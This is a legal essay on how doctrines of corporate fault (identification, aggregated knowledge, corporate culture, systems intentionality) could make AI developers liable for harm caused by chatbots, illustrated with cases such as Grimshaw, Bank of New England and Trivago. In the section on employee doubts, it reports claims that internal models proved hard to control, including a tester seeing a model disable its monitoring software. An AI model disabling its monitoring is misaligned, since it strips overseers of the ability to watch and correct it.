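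The rule can apply to American developers. McDermott Will & Schulte's *The UK Crime & Policing Act 2026* (2026) advises that it covers foreign companies, and senior managers wherever they work. A company is exempt if all the conduct took place abroad and the company would not have committed the offence by doing the same thing itself. If a vice-president approved a release in San Francisco and the harm occurred in Leeds, lawyers would have to argue over whether the particular offence extends that far.

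Section 250 still requires an individual to have committed the offence. If one manager knew about a danger and another made the decision, the section does not combine the first manager's knowledge with the second's decision.

### Managing agents in California

Similarly, under section 3294(b) of California's Civil Code, a corporation pays punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent was at fault. That person can be at fault without doing the harmful act, by authorising or ratifying (approving afterwards) an employee's conduct, or by knowingly employing an unfit person in conscious disregard of others.

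The leading case on managing agents is the California Supreme Court's *White v. Ultramar, Inc.* (1999). Thomas White, an assistant manager at a convenience store, testified at a former boss's unemployment benefits hearing. Lorraine Salla, the zone manager, fired him the same day, officially for taking a soda without paying. A jury awarded him $42,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages. The court held that a managing agent must have "substantial independent authority and judgment", so that their decisions ultimately determine corporate policy. The power to hire and fire is not enough on its own, but Salla met the standard. Lord Reid's reasoning would not have treated Tesco's area controllers as the company, although they also supervised a group of shops.

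"Corporate policy" is open to argument too. Horvitz & Levy's *Court of Appeal vacates punitive damages* (2018) describes the standard as fairly high, and the courts have sometimes required formal policies that affect much of the company. Someone who decides that all the company's models will learn from user ratings is probably making policy in that sense, but probably not an engineer who loosens one model's refusals for a week.

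The best precedent for an AI release is the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981). The court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over the Pinto, although an Indiana jury had acquitted the company of reckless homicide over the same model. Crash tests had shown that the car's fuel tank could rupture in low-speed rear-end collisions, and several witnesses said that the results went up the chain of command. Robert Alexander, a vice-president, admitted to a colleague that he knew about them. Harold MacDonald, another vice-president, chaired the product review meetings and attended one that considered a report on the tests and postponed any correction. A report for a meeting in April 1971 recommended waiting two years to fit a protective lining that cost $4 to $8 per car, a delay that would save $20.9 million.

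Two senior engineers also knew about the defect but said they were powerless to change the design. Ford argued that their knowledge did not count. The court replied that the engineers had either raised the matter with management or kept quiet because they knew management's attitude, and in both cases managers had made the decision.

The court in *Grimshaw* applied rules slightly more favourable to claimants than today's. It used an earlier version of the managing agent test, which the legislature later refined and wrote into section 3294(b). It also refused to require clear and convincing evidence, which claimants must now provide.

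### Applying the rules to a release

Suppose a developer is about to launch a homework chatbot for teenagers. Testers pose as 15-year-olds who want to lose weight quickly, and the chatbot recommends a dangerous fast in 3 of 100 conversations. After the launch, a girl follows similar advice and ends up in hospital. Her lawyers want to know who set the training objective, who saw the test results and who approved the launch.

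| | Research lead | Head of testing | Chief product officer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part in the release | Chose to reward answers that users rated highly | Reported the test results and recommended a delay | Signed the launch |
| Awareness of the danger | None | Full | Read that "minor issues with diet advice remain" |
| Is this person the company under *Tesco*? | No | No | Only if the board gave her full discretion over launches |
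| Senior manager under section 250? | Perhaps | Perhaps | Almost certainly |
| Officer or managing agent in California? | Perhaps, if she sets the objective for all models | Probably not, if others decide | Almost certainly |

Only the chief product officer clearly counts under the newer rules, so the case depends on what she knew. "Minor issues" is a poor description of advice that could kill someone, so a jury might believe she imagined nothing worse than a bad recipe. The girl's lawyers would look for a reply asking what the issues were, or a record showing that she opened the full results. An email in which she told the head of testing to keep the numbers out of her briefing would help them more, because it would suggest wilful blindness.

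The head of testing knew everything, but he tried to stop the launch, so he was not reckless. The research lead made a choice that may have caused the problem, but she never heard about the problem. If the chief product officer really was unaware of it, none of them is guilty of recklessness, and under this doctrine neither is the company.

The position may change after the launch. If complaints about fasting advice reach the chief product officer in March and the chatbot is still giving that advice in June, she can no longer say that she didn't know. In California, section 3294(b) refers to an employer approving the conduct of an employee, and a chatbot is not an employee. It would therefore be safer for the claimant to rely on the officer's own decision to keep the product online than to argue that she approved the chatbot's conduct.

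### Who has to approve a release

The largest developers have published documents that identify who is responsible for some of these decisions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee made the final decision on deployment, including whether to accept any remaining risk, and a board committee provided oversight. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in May 2025, assigned the decision to the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 was less specific and left the decision to an "appropriate corporate governance body".

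Documents like OpenAI's and Anthropic's help a claimant because they identify a senior person who was supposed to see the evidence. With Google DeepMind, the claimant would first have to find out who sat on the relevant body. Section 250 doesn't require autonomy, but under the strict test in the Barclays case, oversight by a board committee might have helped the company, because it suggests that the chief executive did not have entire autonomy.

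These frameworks cover extreme dangers such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks. The decision to release a homework chatbot despite its diet advice might go through a different process, with more junior people and fewer documents. Companies also revise the frameworks often, so a court would need the version in force at launch. The framework shows who should have read the report, but the claimant still has to prove that the person read it.

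### When the programmer's knowledge is enough

Identification is easiest when the person who built the system also runs the company. In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore case about the extreme fallback price, B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, was also one of its directors. His fallback price for ether, a cryptocurrency, was 10 bitcoin. In April 2017, when ether was trading at about 0.04 bitcoin, B2C2's program sold about 309 ether for about 3,090 bitcoin, compared with about 12 bitcoin at the market price.

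The majority of the Court of Appeal considered what Boonen knew between writing the program and the trades. It asked whether he had realised that only someone making a mistake would ever pay 10 bitcoin, and whether he meant to take advantage of such a mistake. He had chosen the price to protect B2C2 when it was trading without market data. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

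The judges could examine why Boonen chose the number 10, but nobody at the homework chatbot's developer chose the advice to fast. The research lead chose to reward high ratings, and she might have been thinking only about making the algebra explanations clearer. Her purpose in making that choice is weak evidence of what anyone thought about dieting.

The important difference between B2C2's program and a chatbot is whether a person made a choice about the particular output. B2C2's program was also deterministic, which chatbots usually are not, but determinism alone does not mean that anyone made such a choice. A developer can remove most of a language model's randomness by setting it to choose the most likely next word every time, and still nobody will have considered the answer in advance.

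The period the majority examined is more helpful to claimants. It ran until the trades, so a court following the same approach could consider everything the relevant people learned between training the model and the harmful conversation. For a learned system, test results and complaints from that period are much better evidence than what the programmer had in mind at the beginning.

### A reason not to tell the boss

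An advantage of the doctrine is that it ties the company's guilt to what an identifiable person knew and did. A company with 5,000 employees does not become reckless because one of them wrote an alarming message that nobody in charge received. The doctrine also gives the company a specific allegation to answer, because the claimant must name the person and produce evidence that they knew. California courts let a claimant prove this indirectly, for example by showing how reports normally reached senior staff, but they have overturned punitive damages when the evidence did not point to such a person.

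The problem with this doctrine is that companies can benefit from ignorance at the top. The law firm Horvitz & Levy describes a California appeal in which a managing agent had made the final decision to dismiss an employee. The punitive damages could not stand because there was no evidence that he knew of any malicious conduct by the subordinates who had recommended the dismissal. Similarly, a developer that sends full test results to its chief product officer is more likely to notice a danger, but it also creates evidence that could later convict it.

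Wilful blindness covers an executive who deliberately avoids finding out, but not one who is uninformed because of ordinary office habits. Suppose a tester reports that the chatbot recommended a dangerous fast in 3 conversations out of 100. Her manager, summarising twelve reports on one page, writes that diet advice needs more work, and in the launch briefing this becomes "minor issues". Nobody has lied or tried to protect the chief product officer, but she approves the launch without knowing what the tester knew.

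## Aggregation: adding up what different teams knew

If no senior person knew enough to make the company guilty, a court can sometimes add up what several employees knew and treat the total as the company's knowledge. Lawyers call this aggregation, or collective knowledge. The employees can be junior, and in the leading case some were bank tellers.

### The Bank of New England

In the 1980s, American banks had to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 within 15 days. Between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough, a regular customer at one branch of the Bank of New England, made 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. For every withdrawal he handed a teller two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. Failing to report was a crime only if it was wilful, so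 prosecutors had to prove that the bank knew about the requirement and intended to disobey it.

The bank said the rule was unclear when no single cheque reached the limit. The trial judge told the jury that if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all". The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts. It acquitted McDonough, and it acquitted the two head tellers, Carol Orlandella and Patricia Murphy, of helping the bank break the law.

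The bank appealed, arguing that the judge had invited the jury to convict it for poor internal communications, which would be mere negligence. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). It reasoned that large companies routinely divide their work and information into small parts, so a company can't claim innocence on the grounds that no single employee had all the parts and understood what they meant together.

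The jury may not have needed to combine what different employees knew, because there was evidence that one person knew everything. Simona Wong, a former teller, testified that Murphy knew the withdrawals were reportable and had once chosen not to report one because McDonough was "a good customer". Head office had sent all head tellers a memo about multiple transactions, and an auditor had discussed the subject with Murphy and Orlandella. Other staff guessed that McDonough was a bookmaker.

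To find that the bank had acted wilfully, the jurors had to decide either that an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. The judge did not tell them to add up different employees' intentions. She told them to consider what the bank had done to inform its staff, check on them and respond to warnings. They could also consider what it did after July 1984. On 7 August the branch manager and head teller learned that McDonough's transactions were reportable. The bank still had time to report his withdrawal of 31 July but did not. By the same reasoning, a developer's response to complaints after a launch can be evidence of its attitude at the time of the launch.

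American prosecutors still use collective knowledge. Law Journal Newsletters' *In the Courts* (2016) describes it as the basis for convicting Pacific Gas & Electric, a Californian utility, after a pipeline explosion near San Francisco in 2010. The jury found the company guilty of five violations of the Pipeline Safety Act and of obstructing the investigation. *PG&E Found Guilty Of Obstruction Of An Agency Proceeding*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes the violations as wilful. But juries don't give reasons, so the verdict doesn't show how much combining different employees' knowledge contributed to it.

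### The limits that later courts set

Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) was advising the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling slightly radioactive material. Its contract restricted conflicts of interest, and SAIC repeatedly certified that it had none. It was also working for two companies involved in this recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises knowingly false claims for public money. The Act's definition of "knowingly" includes actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth.

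In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (SAIC), a False Claims Act case, the trial judge told the jurors to treat what all the employees knew as "one collective pool of information". If the pool gave a reasonably complete picture of the false claims, they could find that SAIC had acted knowingly. The jury found against SAIC, which was ordered to pay about $6.5 million. In 2010, the D.C. Circuit set the verdict aside and ordered a new trial.

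Judge David Tatel objected that the instruction let the jury turn a communication failure into fraud. The jurors could have found SAIC liable even if nobody there knew about both the contract and the other clients, and the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The same court had earlier held, in a case against Air France, that employees' separate acts of negligence cannot combine into a wrongful corporate intent. In a case against Philip Morris, it had said it was "dubious" of collective intent.

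The D.C. Circuit distinguished *Bank of New England* partly on the ground that proof of intent in that case had depended on specific employees. That reading is generous, because the jury had acquitted both head tellers and could have inferred intent from the bank's flagrant indifference instead.

Under the decision, claimants may still be able to establish deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard if they prove that a contractor's structure prevented it from learning the truth. Suppose a developer stores its incident log where the people who approve releases cannot read it. This is probably innocent if the reason was to protect users' privacy, but if a manager wrote that the release team would be "better off not seeing this", that would suggest deliberate ignorance.

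Securities fraud cases raise the same problem when a company makes a misleading statement to investors. The claimant must prove scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or recklessness about the truth. In the Seventh Circuit's *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc.* (2008), Judge Richard Posner wrote that a court could sometimes infer scienter without naming a guilty individual. His hypothetical example, quoted in The D&O Diary (2008), was General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. Somebody senior enough to approve the announcement would have known it was false.

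In Posner's example, the court infers that at least one individual had the whole guilty state of mind, although the claimant can't yet say who. He contrasted this with careless mistakes by managers who had received false information from employees below them. His approach is sometimes called "collective scienter", but the inference doesn't depend on adding up what different people knew.

In a 2004 case against INSpire Insurance Solutions, the Fifth Circuit looked for scienter in the officials responsible for the statement. That rule can let a company escape liability too easily. Suppose a press office drafts an announcement that a model passed its safety tests, without having seen the results. The chief executive knows the model failed, but she reads the draft and says nothing, and the announcement goes out. The press office was honest and she made no statement, so on a strict view the company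 did not lie. Even so, most courts look for one person's state of mind in securities cases, according to *What Is a Corporate Mind?* (2024).

### Can a court add up purposes?

In a footnote to their recent work on AI, Mukherjee and Chang go further than these cases. They claim that courts can aggregate the "knowledge and purpose" of many employees into a single corporate mind, and they cite *Bank of New England*. But the passage they quote from the judgment is only about knowledge, and the trial judge dealt with purpose separately. Their main proposal, to treat what a developer rewarded in training as evidence of its intent, does not depend on this claim.

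Brady writes in *Beyond Respondeat Superior* that courts have aggregated employees' knowledge "to attribute intent or awareness to the firm". This is partly right about awareness, at least in the First Circuit, but the claim about intent conflicts with the D.C. Circuit's decisions.

It makes sense to treat knowledge and purpose differently, because what different people know can be combined in a way that their purposes cannot. If one guard knows that the back door is unlocked and another knows that the alarm is off, it follows that a burglar could get in unnoticed, even if neither guard works this out. But suppose a developer's growth team wants people to have longer conversations with its chatbot, and its design team wants the chatbot to sound warmer. One night the chatbot keeps a suicidal teenager talking until morning and never suggests calling anyone. Both teams' choices contributed to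 this, but neither team wanted it, and their combined aims do not amount to a wish to harm the teenager.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) starts from the same difficulty. It describes harm from AI agents as emerging from product development, perhaps through poor data or a lack of testing, without any one person intending or foreseeing it. It suggests, among other things, making developers liable as a group. If they release an agent without safeguards, we could deduce that they did not intend it to have any. The paper acknowledges that this would require changes to civil and criminal law. The deduction is also weakened by the possibility that people who leave out a safeguard never thought about the danger.

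### A sum that nobody did

Consider a developer with a popular chatbot. The numbers here are invented and deliberately round. The safety team has found that 1% of long conversations with people in crisis go badly, for example because the chatbot agrees with a user that nobody would miss him. The usage team knows that 100,000 of these conversations happen every week. Neither team has seen the other's figure, so nobody has done the multiplication:

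0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 bad conversations a week

Whether the company knows about the 1,000, and whether it is reckless, depends on which version of the doctrine a court applies.

| Version | Does the company know about the 1,000? | Is it reckless to keep the chatbot running? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adding, as under the senior manager rule | Only if a senior person had both figures | Only if a senior person was aware of a serious risk and went ahead |
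| Everything goes into one pool, as SAIC's trial judge instructed | Yes | Probably, if pooled knowledge counts as awareness |
| The First Circuit's approach, applied by analogy | Yes | Only with a guilty employee or flagrant indifference by the company |
| The D.C. Circuit's approach, applied by analogy | No, unless an employee had both figures | Only if an employee was reckless, or the company's structure shows that it was |

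Pooling works best for duties to report. Suppose a law required developers to notify a regulator if they knew that more than 500 crisis conversations a week were going badly. The law would be meant to make companies collect their figures and pass them on. It would defeat that purpose to excuse a developer because its teams never spoke to each other, just as it would have to excuse the bank because each teller knew only part of the rule.

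Recklessness is harder, because it requires awareness of the risk. Adding the two figures gives the size of the risk but does not show that anyone considered it. Suppose a third team, the engineers, knows that a fix would take a week. Together, the staff now know enough to show that the risk was serious and that there was no good reason to take it, but nobody has decided to take it. Punishing the company for recklessness would mean punishing it for failing to bring three facts together, which is normally negligence.

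The usage figure may matter less than it seems. A 1% chance of a harmful reply is serious for someone in crisis, whatever the total, and anyone running a popular chatbot can guess that many of its users are in crisis. A claimant might therefore do better to prove that one executive read the safety team's report than to argue about the total.

It would also matter when the same people first saw both figures. Suppose the safety team finishes its report on 1 March, the two figures first appear on the same slide at a meeting on 10 May, and about 10,000 conversations go badly in between. For those ten weeks, the claimant may have only a negligence case, unless someone deliberately kept the figures apart. If the executives at the meeting leave the chatbot unchanged, the claimant can argue that they were reckless from then on, without having to add up what different teams knew.

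### Measuring what a company can find out

An AI system that can search every team's documents makes it much easier to bring such figures together. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, argues that this should change what a company is considered to know. He builds on the theory of extended cognition, in which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a notebook or phone can be part of someone's mind. A company's databases and AI tools would similarly be part of its mind, and the company would know any fact it could retrieve and verify quickly and reliably.

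Perrier gives each available method of finding something out a score between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − *e*) / (1 + *T*/*t*)

Here *T* is the time the method is expected to take, *t* is a reference time that depends on the context, and *e* is the total error rate. An AI search can miss the relevant document (with probability *r*), misstate what it found (*g*) or fail in the final check (*v*). If these errors are independent, then:

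*e* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *g*)(1 − *v*)

The company's score for a fact is the score of its best method. The company counts as knowing the fact if that score reaches a threshold, which would depend on the legal rule.

Suppose finding and combining the two chatbot figures by hand would take 40 hours, and the reference time is 10 minutes. The score is about 0.004 even if the staff make no mistakes. The developer then installs an AI assistant that can search both teams' files and answer in one minute, with error rates of 5%, 4% and 2% at the three stages. The score rises to about 0.81, so the company now passes a threshold of 0.7, although the two teams have still never spoken to each other.

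Perrier would also require the company to have run the search before it counts as having actual knowledge. A company that could have run the search but did not would have only constructive knowledge, meaning that it ought to have known. Deliberately avoiding a quick and reliable search would be evidence of wilful blindness. In one of his examples, a regulator warns a financial firm about patterns that suggest sanctions evasion, and a manager tells compliance staff not to run any new checks before the next audit. His example of recklessness is a company that uses self-driving software in snow after simulations showed a high error rate in winter conditions.

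The proposal would weaken the excuse that the information was buried among a million documents. It would do less to prove recklessness, because a search tool normally returns only what people search for. A search using the assistant could have shown within a minute how many crisis conversations were going badly, but nobody thought to run one. The D.C. Circuit rejected pooling because it imposed liability for "loose constructive knowledge".

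The harder case is an assistant that works out the figure by itself and puts it in a weekly summary that nobody opens. Brady would treat AI systems as part of the corporate collective, so the figure might count as the company's knowledge, but the instruction in *Bank of New England* covered only what employees knew. The unread summary is good evidence that the company could easily have known the figure, but it does little to show that anyone consciously disregarded the danger.

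Perrier's simulation shows how much the scores depend on the reference time. He compared two imaginary companies searching 62 invented documents, some of which used euphemisms such as "market harmony" for price fixing. One company used a keyword search, which missed relevant documents in two of four tasks. The other used an AI search and made no errors. In the other two tasks, the keyword search also made no errors, but it took about six seconds instead of two, and its scores of 0.62 and 0.63 fell below the threshold of 0.7. This would mean the company didn't know something it could look up correctly in six seconds, which seems strange. The scores imply a reference time of ten seconds. With a reference time of one minute, both would have been about 0.91.

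Perrier calls the simulation a toy, and a court could choose a more sensible reference time. But someone would have to justify both that time and the threshold before the court could use the score to decide a case.

### When employees doubt their own models

Employees also have opinions about danger, and these are harder to add up than figures. The Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or even impossible to control. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others think the companies should stop training new models.

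An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

These beliefs cannot be combined into a belief held by the company. If one researcher thinks the models are fixable and another thinks they are not, pooling their views does not produce a single conclusion. But the facts behind such views can be pooled. Under the approach in *Bank of New England*, a tester's observation that a model disabled its monitoring software could be included because she learned it in the course of her job. The same approach would give little weight to a remark an accountant heard at lunch that the models were frightening.

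An employee's opinion is most plausibly the company's when it has gone through the company's procedure for making decisions, as in Peter French's account of corporate reasons. For example, a tester might write that a model is unsafe to release. If the release committee adopts her conclusion, it is plausibly the company's too. If the committee rejects it for stated reasons, the company does not share her belief, but it can hardly deny being aware of the risk she described. If her report never leaves her team, a claimant still has to argue about aggregation or the company's structure.

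Showing that a company knew of the general danger does not require adding up what junior staff think. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development across the industry. Neither company could easily claim that its leaders had never considered that advanced models might be dangerous. A claimant would still have to link this general awareness to a specific model and a specific kind of harm. Declining to release a model because of such doubts is also close to the opposite of disregarding them, although using the model internally carries its own risks.

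Several employees told Mills that executives were out of touch with how severe the risks had become. Under the identification doctrine, this ignorance could help the companies, unless the executives had deliberately avoided finding out. When Congress extended the False Claims Act to cover deliberate ignorance, a Senate committee described the "ostrich-like" conduct of officers who insulate themselves from what their subordinates are doing. To tell deliberate ignorance from the ordinary kind, a court would need to know what the employees had reported, to whom, and what answer they got.

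## Corporate culture: reading intent from systems and practices

Unlike identification and aggregation, which start with what particular employees knew, the corporate culture doctrine starts with how the company normally works, including its rules, its habits and what its staff expect to get away with. If these practices encouraged or tolerated an offence, a court can use them to establish the company's fault. Australia adopted a rule of this kind in section 12.3 of its federal Criminal Code.

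### Section 12.3

A company has the intention, knowledge or recklessness that an offence requires if it "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. The official guide, the Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*, sets out four ways for prosecutors to prove this:

- The board of directors carried out the conduct intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, or authorised or permitted the offence.
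- A "high managerial agent" did so. This is someone with enough responsibility that their conduct can fairly be taken to represent the company's policy.
- The company had a corporate culture that directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to breaches of the law in question.
- The company failed to create and maintain a culture that required people to obey that law.

The section defines corporate culture as "an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice" in the company generally or in the part of it where the relevant activity took place. Prosecutors could therefore rely on carelessness about safety in the group that releases chatbots, without showing that the whole AI developer was careless. If the engineer who committed the offence reasonably believed that a senior manager would have approved of it, that is also evidence of the culture, even if the staff handbook said otherwise.

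The company has a due diligence defence only where prosecutors rely on a high managerial agent. In that case, the company avoids liability if it proves that it took proper care to prevent the conduct. The defence does not apply to the culture provisions, but a company that took such care could often deny that it had a culture of tolerating the offence.

Lawyers disagree about whether a company's culture can count as the guilty mind when no individual had one. Eric Colvin, a law professor, argues that it can. The Attorney-General's Department disagrees and gives the example of a construction company that neglects safety, where a crane driver breaks the safety rules and kills a rigger. The company could be guilty of manslaughter by negligence, but if a bad safety culture were also enough for intention, nothing would separate that manslaughter from murder. In the Department's view, the company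 is guilty of murder only if the driver had the state of mind for murder and the company had a culture that tolerated murder or failed to forbid it.

This disagreement could decide whether an AI company is convicted. No individual was clearly reckless at the developer whose homework chatbot recommended dangerous fasts, so the company would probably escape conviction under the official view. On Colvin's view, prosecutors could still argue that the company was reckless in how it handled its test results.

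### Why prosecutors have hardly used it

*Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality* (Bant and Faugno, 2024) reports that, as of January 2024, no court had decided a case on the basis of the culture provisions. One prosecution, *R v Potter*, went to trial on them, but the court dismissed it before the jury could consider it, partly because the offence required dishonesty, which section 12.3 does not mention.

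The Law Commission of England and Wales considered the Australian rule in 2022 and left it out of the options it gave the government. It thought the concept unclear and the evidence hard to assemble, especially for prosecutors who are expected to bring only strong cases. Bant and Faugno add the more basic problem that the Australian rule does not explain how a culture amounts to intention, as opposed to knowledge or recklessness.

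The Australian Law Reform Commission (2020) reviewed the regime after the government referred to its complexity. Bant and Faugno report that the commission offered the government two options. The first was to keep the culture rule, clarify that no individual need have committed the complete offence, and repeal the fourth method of proof. The commission proposed the repeal because it thought prosecutors should not have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a culture did not exist. The second option was to attribute an individual's state of mind to the company, subject to a defence of reasonable precautions.

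Culture matters more once a court has found a company liable. Australian judges consider whether a company has a culture of compliance when they set penalties, and official inquiries have examined culture when deciding whether casino operators were fit to hold a licence. So for an AI developer in Australia, evidence of culture is currently more likely to increase a penalty than to secure a conviction.

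### Systems intentionality

Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, developed systems intentionality partly to supply the missing link between corporate culture and particular mental states. In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, Bant (2025) argues that a company's systems, policies and practices both reveal and constitute its state of mind.

1. Identify the system. This means what the company actually does, which may differ from its written policy. It includes bonuses, scripts, default settings and the handling of complaints. Steps that the company leaves out count too.
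2. Work out what the system is apt to produce. Running a system is always deliberate in a general sense, because people set up systems to coordinate behaviour for some purpose. Whether the company intended a particular result depends on the features of the system.
3. Ask whether the company kept the system running knowing this. Bant presumes that a company knows the features its system needs in order to work as designed. If the company says the result was an accident, it has to prove it.

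Bant illustrates this with a cook. Someone who follows a cake recipe shows that they mean to bake a cake, even if a machine beats the eggs and the helper folding in the flour secretly hopes the cake will flop. If pancakes come out instead, the cook can try to prove that something went wrong, such as a broken food processor. But that explanation is hard to believe if the cook makes pancakes every week and never changes the recipe.

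*ACCC v Trivago*, a case brought by the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), shows how the steps would apply to an algorithm. Trivago's website compared hotel prices from different booking sites, and its television advertisements promised "the best price". For each hotel, the site displayed one offer in large green type. The booking sites paid Trivago a fee for each click, and the size of the fee was a very significant factor in which offer the algorithm put in green.

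The Federal Court of Australia's penalty judgment, *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), reports that the algorithm chose a more expensive offer over a cheaper one in 66.8% of listings. Between December 2016 and September 2019, users clicked through to booking sites about 111 million times, and 93% of those clicks were on the green offer. About 57 million clicks were on a green offer that was not the cheapest for that hotel.

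Here the system is Trivago's advertisements, page design, fees and algorithm together. It tended to direct people to more expensive rooms while presenting them as bargains. Trivago almost certainly knew about the fee arrangement, because its payments from booking sites depended on it. Trivago also revised the website several times, for instance by adding explanations that appeared when the cursor hovered over part of the page. The judge, Mark Moshinsky, still found the site misleading in all four periods he considered.

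Moshinsky ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million. The ACCC had asked for at least A$90 million, and Trivago had argued for no more than A$15 million. According to The New Daily (2022), he concluded that the conduct was intentional and had cost consumers about A$30 million. Trivago had admitted receiving about A$58 million in fees from clicks on offers that were not the cheapest. It had already lost an appeal against the liability ruling (ACCC, *Trivago loses appeal after misleading consumers over hotel ads*).

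No court had endorsed Bant's theory at the time, and the ban on misleading conduct did not require proof of intent. Moshinsky's comment was about the seriousness of the conduct, which affected the penalty. A company can also deliberately run a misleading ranking to earn fees without aiming to deceive. The case is therefore good evidence that courts will call an algorithm's results intentional when the company set up the incentive behind them, but it did not establish a general rule about corporate minds.

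### What the High Court accepted

A court did endorse the theory two years later, in *Productivity Partners v ACCC*. Captain Cook College sold online courses, and the Australian government paid students' fees directly to the college. The students owed the government those fees plus a 20% loan charge, and the debt arose just after a cut-off date in each unit of study. The college knew that recruiters sometimes enrolled people who did not realise they had signed up or who were unsuited to the course.

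Two checks had reduced this risk. According to Bant, about half the students withdrew before the cut-off date while the checks were in place. The college removed both in September 2015, and its income rose sharply. According to the High Court of Australia's summary of its decision in *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), this system of conduct was unconscionable, which is a breach of Australian consumer law.

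Justice Gordon reasoned that corporations "think" and act through systems, and that systems are "inherently purposive". In her view, removing the checks showed that the college intended to profit at the students' expense. Justice Edelman accepted that the college may not have wanted unsuitable students for their own sake, but reasoned that it had chosen to enrol them as a means to profit. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, counts Justices Steward and Beech-Jones as supporting Gordon's reasoning, which would make four of the seven judges sympathetic to a systems approach. Bant calls their endorsement arguable.

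Gordon and Edelman may disagree about which systems count. Edelman referred to a system "built with the authority of senior persons controlling the company", while Gordon accepted that a system could develop organically as a practice. Bant prefers the broader view, because executives could otherwise escape by saying they had never approved a practice that everyone followed. The difference would matter to an AI developer whose engineers habitually launched products before the test results arrived, if no executive had approved the practice.

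The decision also left the older doctrine in place. Blake Wills, the college's acting chief executive for part of the period, knew the essential facts and took part in the conduct, so he was liable too. The court attributed his knowledge to the parent company, where he was chief operating officer, and held it liable as well. The court did not have to decide whether a company can be reckless when nobody in charge knew about the danger.

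An earlier case against another college, Empower, comes closer to that situation. Empower recruited students through agents who had almost no training and worked on commission, and it had no process for making sure the agents obeyed consumer law. The regulator did not allege that any particular officer knew of specific misconduct by a recruiter. As Bant recounts, the judge still found that the system reflected "a callous indifference" to consumer protection, which Bant considers likely to be a form of recklessness.

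### Inferring a company's state of mind as we do a person's

*Corporate Criminal Minds* (2016), by the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis, proposes a simpler approach in which jurors would infer a company's mental state from its conduct and the circumstances, as they already do with people. They would look at the company as a whole, rather than at individual employees, and decide which mental state best explains its conduct. Diamantis cites cognitive science research suggesting that people ordinarily use the same psychological mechanisms to judge the minds of groups and individuals.

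If three customers told a man who sold ladders that a rung had snapped, and he kept selling the same ladders and stopped answering the phone, jurors would probably conclude that he knew about the danger and did not care. Under Diamantis's approach, they could draw the same conclusion about a ladder company that behaved this way, without finding out who took the calls.

Diamantis argues that current American law, which attributes employees' crimes to their employer, can punish companies that are not at fault and spare companies that are. In *Sun-Diamond Growers*, a lobbyist defrauded his employer to make illegal payments to politicians who were his friends. The court upheld charges against the company, although the company looked more like a victim. The reverse happened after a British ferry sailed with its bow doors open and capsized, killing nearly 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness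 at every level of the company, but the company escaped a manslaughter conviction because no single employee had been grossly negligent. Diamantis also rejects Peter French's account of corporate decision structures as naive about how complex companies work.

His approach would help in cases like these, but its weakness is that a company employee who hears a warning, unlike the lone ladder seller, may have no say over sales. If jurors overlook this, they are in effect pooling what different employees knew, as the collective knowledge doctrine does, and Diamantis himself thinks that doctrine makes matters worse. To avoid this, jurors would have to ask whether poor communication explains the company's conduct equally well.

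The approach also leaves the burden of proof with the prosecutor or claimant, as in an ordinary trial. But under Bant's theory, once the claimant has shown what the system does, the company has to prove that the result was a mistake. That is a serious change in a criminal case, where a jury may be unsure whether the harm was deliberate.

### Applying these ideas to a trained model

In *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* (2024), Bant wrote that the implications of the High Court's reasoning reached almost every kind of corporate wrongdoing, including wrongdoing through AI. She treats automated tools as parts of a company's system and denies that code makes autonomous decisions. This view fits Trivago's ranking algorithm well, but it is harder to apply to a language model, because its makers did not choose most of what it says.

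If a developer runs its own chatbot, the model is clearly part of the company's system for serving customers. In *The Body Corporate*, Diamantis (2020) distinguishes the parts of a company that can act for it from whatever does its thinking, and argues that non-human systems may belong among the parts that act. A court could therefore treat the homework chatbot's advice to fast as the company's act without treating it as the company's thought. This distinction would also discourage jurors from reading a chatbot's warm or callous tone as the attitude of the people who run the company.

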